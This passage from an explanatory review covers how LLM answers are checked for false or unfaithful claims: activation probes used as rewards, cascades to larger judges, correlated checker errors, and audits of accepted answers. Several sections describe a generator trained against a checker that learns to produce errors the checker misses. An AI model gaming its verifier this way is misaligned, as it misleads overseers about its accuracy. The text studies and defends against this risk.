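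Gemini 2.5 Pro, using web search, first labelled the claims in Gemma's answers. The researchers then trained probes to predict the labels from Gemma's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Two of these probes locate claims and flag doubtful ones. Gemma then keeps, retracts or corrects each flagged claim, and two more probes score its retractions and corrections. The reward combines those scores with the original Gemma's assessment of whether the text is clear and relevant.

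The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the new text, rather than those of the model being trained. Otherwise, training could change how the model represents false claims so that the probes no longer recognised them, without making the text more accurate. With a frozen copy, the model can change the score only by changing what it writes. It could still learn to write false statements that the copy represents as true, as with any fixed checker. Prasad and colleagues found that the model learned the intended behaviour instead, but accept that this might change with more training.

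The full system reduced false claims by 58%. Ten percentage points came from the trained model initially making fewer false claims, and 13 came from its corrections and retractions. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections and retractions into the answer while the model was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not simply learned to write less.

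About 85% of the claims the probes flagged were false, but the probes found only 56% of all false claims. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation, so any mistakes it made consistently would not show up in the results. The researchers did check some of its labels by hand.

The probes are attractive mainly because they cost less. Scoring the first 300 training steps with them cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. They were also nearly 15 percentage points better than Gemma's own written ratings at choosing the best of 256 attempts at a correction. A probe is tiny, but it needs the activations of a 12-billion-parameter model, which is larger than most small checkers.

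### Sending uncertain cases to a larger model

Prasad and colleagues suggest using a more compute-intensive verifier when a probe's result is uncertain. This approach, often called a *cascade*, works with any checker that gives a score. The small checker decides the clear cases and passes the rest to a larger judge.

Suppose a generator writes 100,000 answers, of which 5% are unfaithful, and a small checker sorts them as follows. The counts are invented.

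| Small checker's verdict | Faithful answers | Unfaithful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently accepted | 80,750 | 1,500 |
| Uncertain | 11,400 | 1,500 |
| Confidently rejected | 2,850 | 2,000 |
| Total | 95,000 | 5,000 |

We assume that the small checker costs $0.03 per 1,000 answers and the large judge $4, that the large judge is always right, and that the small checker would get half of the uncertain cases wrong if it had to decide them alone.

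| Method | Misses | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small checker alone | 2,250 | 8,550 | $3 |
| Uncertain answers go to the large judge | 1,500 | 2,850 | $55 |
| Uncertain and rejected answers go to the large judge | 1,500 | 0 | $74 |
| Large judge checks everything | 0 | 0 | $400 |

Escalation removes two-thirds of the false alarms for 14% of the cost of using the large judge throughout. But even a perfect judge cannot recover the 1,500 unfaithful answers that the small checker confidently accepted, because it never sees them. The most that a cascade can detect is

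1 − (share of unfaithful answers that the small checker confidently accepts),

which is 70% here. If the generator had trained against this checker and 80% of its remaining errors now got confident acceptances, the limit would be 20%.

The assumed prices come from *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), which tested five inexpensive models that return a fixed verdict and a probability. Checking 2,675 RAGTruth answers cost about $0.09 with Perplexity Decider, one of the five, and $10.97 with GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose LLM. Both had a balanced accuracy of about 82.7%, but Perplexity Decider missed 31.5% of the unfaithful answers and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the faithful ones, while GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. A cascade with Perplexity Decider as its first stage would start with few false alarms but many misses to recover.

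Liu and colleagues built cascades from the inexpensive models alone. The most accurate model judged every answer and passed those it was least confident about to the second-best, which could pass some on to the third. They set the share of answers to pass on, rather than a fixed confidence threshold, because the models' probabilities are distributed differently. For three of five kinds of error, including unsupported statements in RAGTruth, the cascades raised balanced accuracy by 1.9 to 3.3 points over the best single model. They matched or beat GPT-6 Sol at 1% to 3% of the cost.

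These gains are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tried 36 combinations of settings on the test items and reported the best result. Most of the models were also overconfident, and their confidence only moderately predicted which verdicts were wrong. A cascade relies on that confidence to choose what to escalate.

*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) warns that a system can seem reliable by escalating almost everything. It recommends reporting how many requests the system answers and its error rate on those, along with workload and cost.

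### When two checkers make the same mistake

Adding a larger judge helps only if it is right in some of the cases the smaller one gets wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found little sign of this when models graded work against written criteria. The larger LLMs repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by Jev, another inexpensive decision model, even when given more time to reason, so cascades gained little. Some of these shared "errors" may reflect unstated conventions or disagreements among the human raters. Grading against criteria also differs from comparing a claim with a source.

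Shared errors are also common outside entailment checking. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models with the same developer or base architecture. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites a finding that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Checkers choose between only two verdicts, so two checkers that are wrong about the same claim always give the same wrong verdict. The relevant measure for them is how often they misjudge the same claims.

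Suppose two checkers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of unfaithful claims, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)].

If a system accepts a claim only when two checkers both accept it, the checkers' combined miss rate depends on how correlated their errors are. If each checker misses 30% of unfaithful claims, both miss 9% when their errors are independent, 19.5% when the correlation is 0.5, and 30% when it is 1. Requiring both to accept also adds false alarms. If each checker wrongly rejects 10% of faithful claims and their errors are independent, together they reject 19%.

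Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine LLMs was worth only about two independent ones, and that the best single judge did better than the panel. By a standard formula, n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ], nine votes are worth two when their average correlation, ρ, is about 0.44. A different model can still contribute something. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, the problems found in two reviews overlapped by 52.2% when both reviews came from the same model, and by 37% to 46% when they came from different models.

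Independence matters most when the checker has supplied the generator's training reward. In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues used their checker to train a generator, and the share of its summaries judged unfaithful fell from 7.3% to 1.1% (from 61 to 9 of 831). But the same checker judged those summaries, and it had found only 60.8% of the unfaithful summaries on RAGTruth. The measured rate would also have fallen if training had taught the generator to make errors that the checker misses. Yu and colleagues caution readers about this.

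Two checkers may not be independent if their training data overlaps or comes from the same model. FactCG's training data includes MiniCheck's, and Si and colleagues trained FaithLens on FactCG's. Seo and colleagues explain that ClearCheck and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck were both trained on examples written by the same Llama model. If a generator is trained against one of these checkers and evaluated with another, the second will probably miss some of the same errors as the first. A method based on asking questions about the text, like the one Roit and colleagues used alongside their human raters, is likely to be a better test.

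### Auditing what the checker accepts

People usually review the answers that a checker flags, which shows how many flags are false alarms but not what the checker missed. To find errors that it missed with high confidence, they also have to read a random sample of the answers it accepted.

In the cascade example, the system accepts 93,650 answers once the large judge has ruled on the uncertain ones, and 1,500 of them (1.6%) are unfaithful. A random sample of 500 accepted answers would contain about eight errors, from which reviewers could estimate that the true rate was probably between 0.7% and 3.1%. At the four minutes per example that Seo and colleagues' reviewers needed, checking the sample would take one person about 33 hours, and a second reviewer would double the total hours. The audit would show roughly how many errors there were and what kinds the checker was missing, although it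 would not find most of the 1,500.

Reviewers can find more errors in the same time by concentrating on claims that combine several passages, claims that contain numbers, and claims on which two dissimilar checkers disagree. But those cases can't be used to estimate the overall error rate, so part of the sample should still be chosen at random.

Human fact-checkers miss errors too, and *GenAudit* is a tool to help them. It shows evidence from the source for claims that seem supported and suggests edits to those that don't. Human raters found that it could detect errors in summaries by eight LLMs, and *GenAudit* also describes a way to catch more errors with little loss of precision. When reviewers audit text that the checker has accepted, though, the tool might make the same mistake as the checker and show them plausible evidence for an unfaithful claim. Having reviewers give a verdict before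 they see the tool's output would reduce that risk.

An audit applies only to the generator whose outputs were sampled, so a new or retrained generator needs a new audit. Operators can also use the errors that reviewers find to help train the next version of the checker, provided they hold some out to test whether it catches them.
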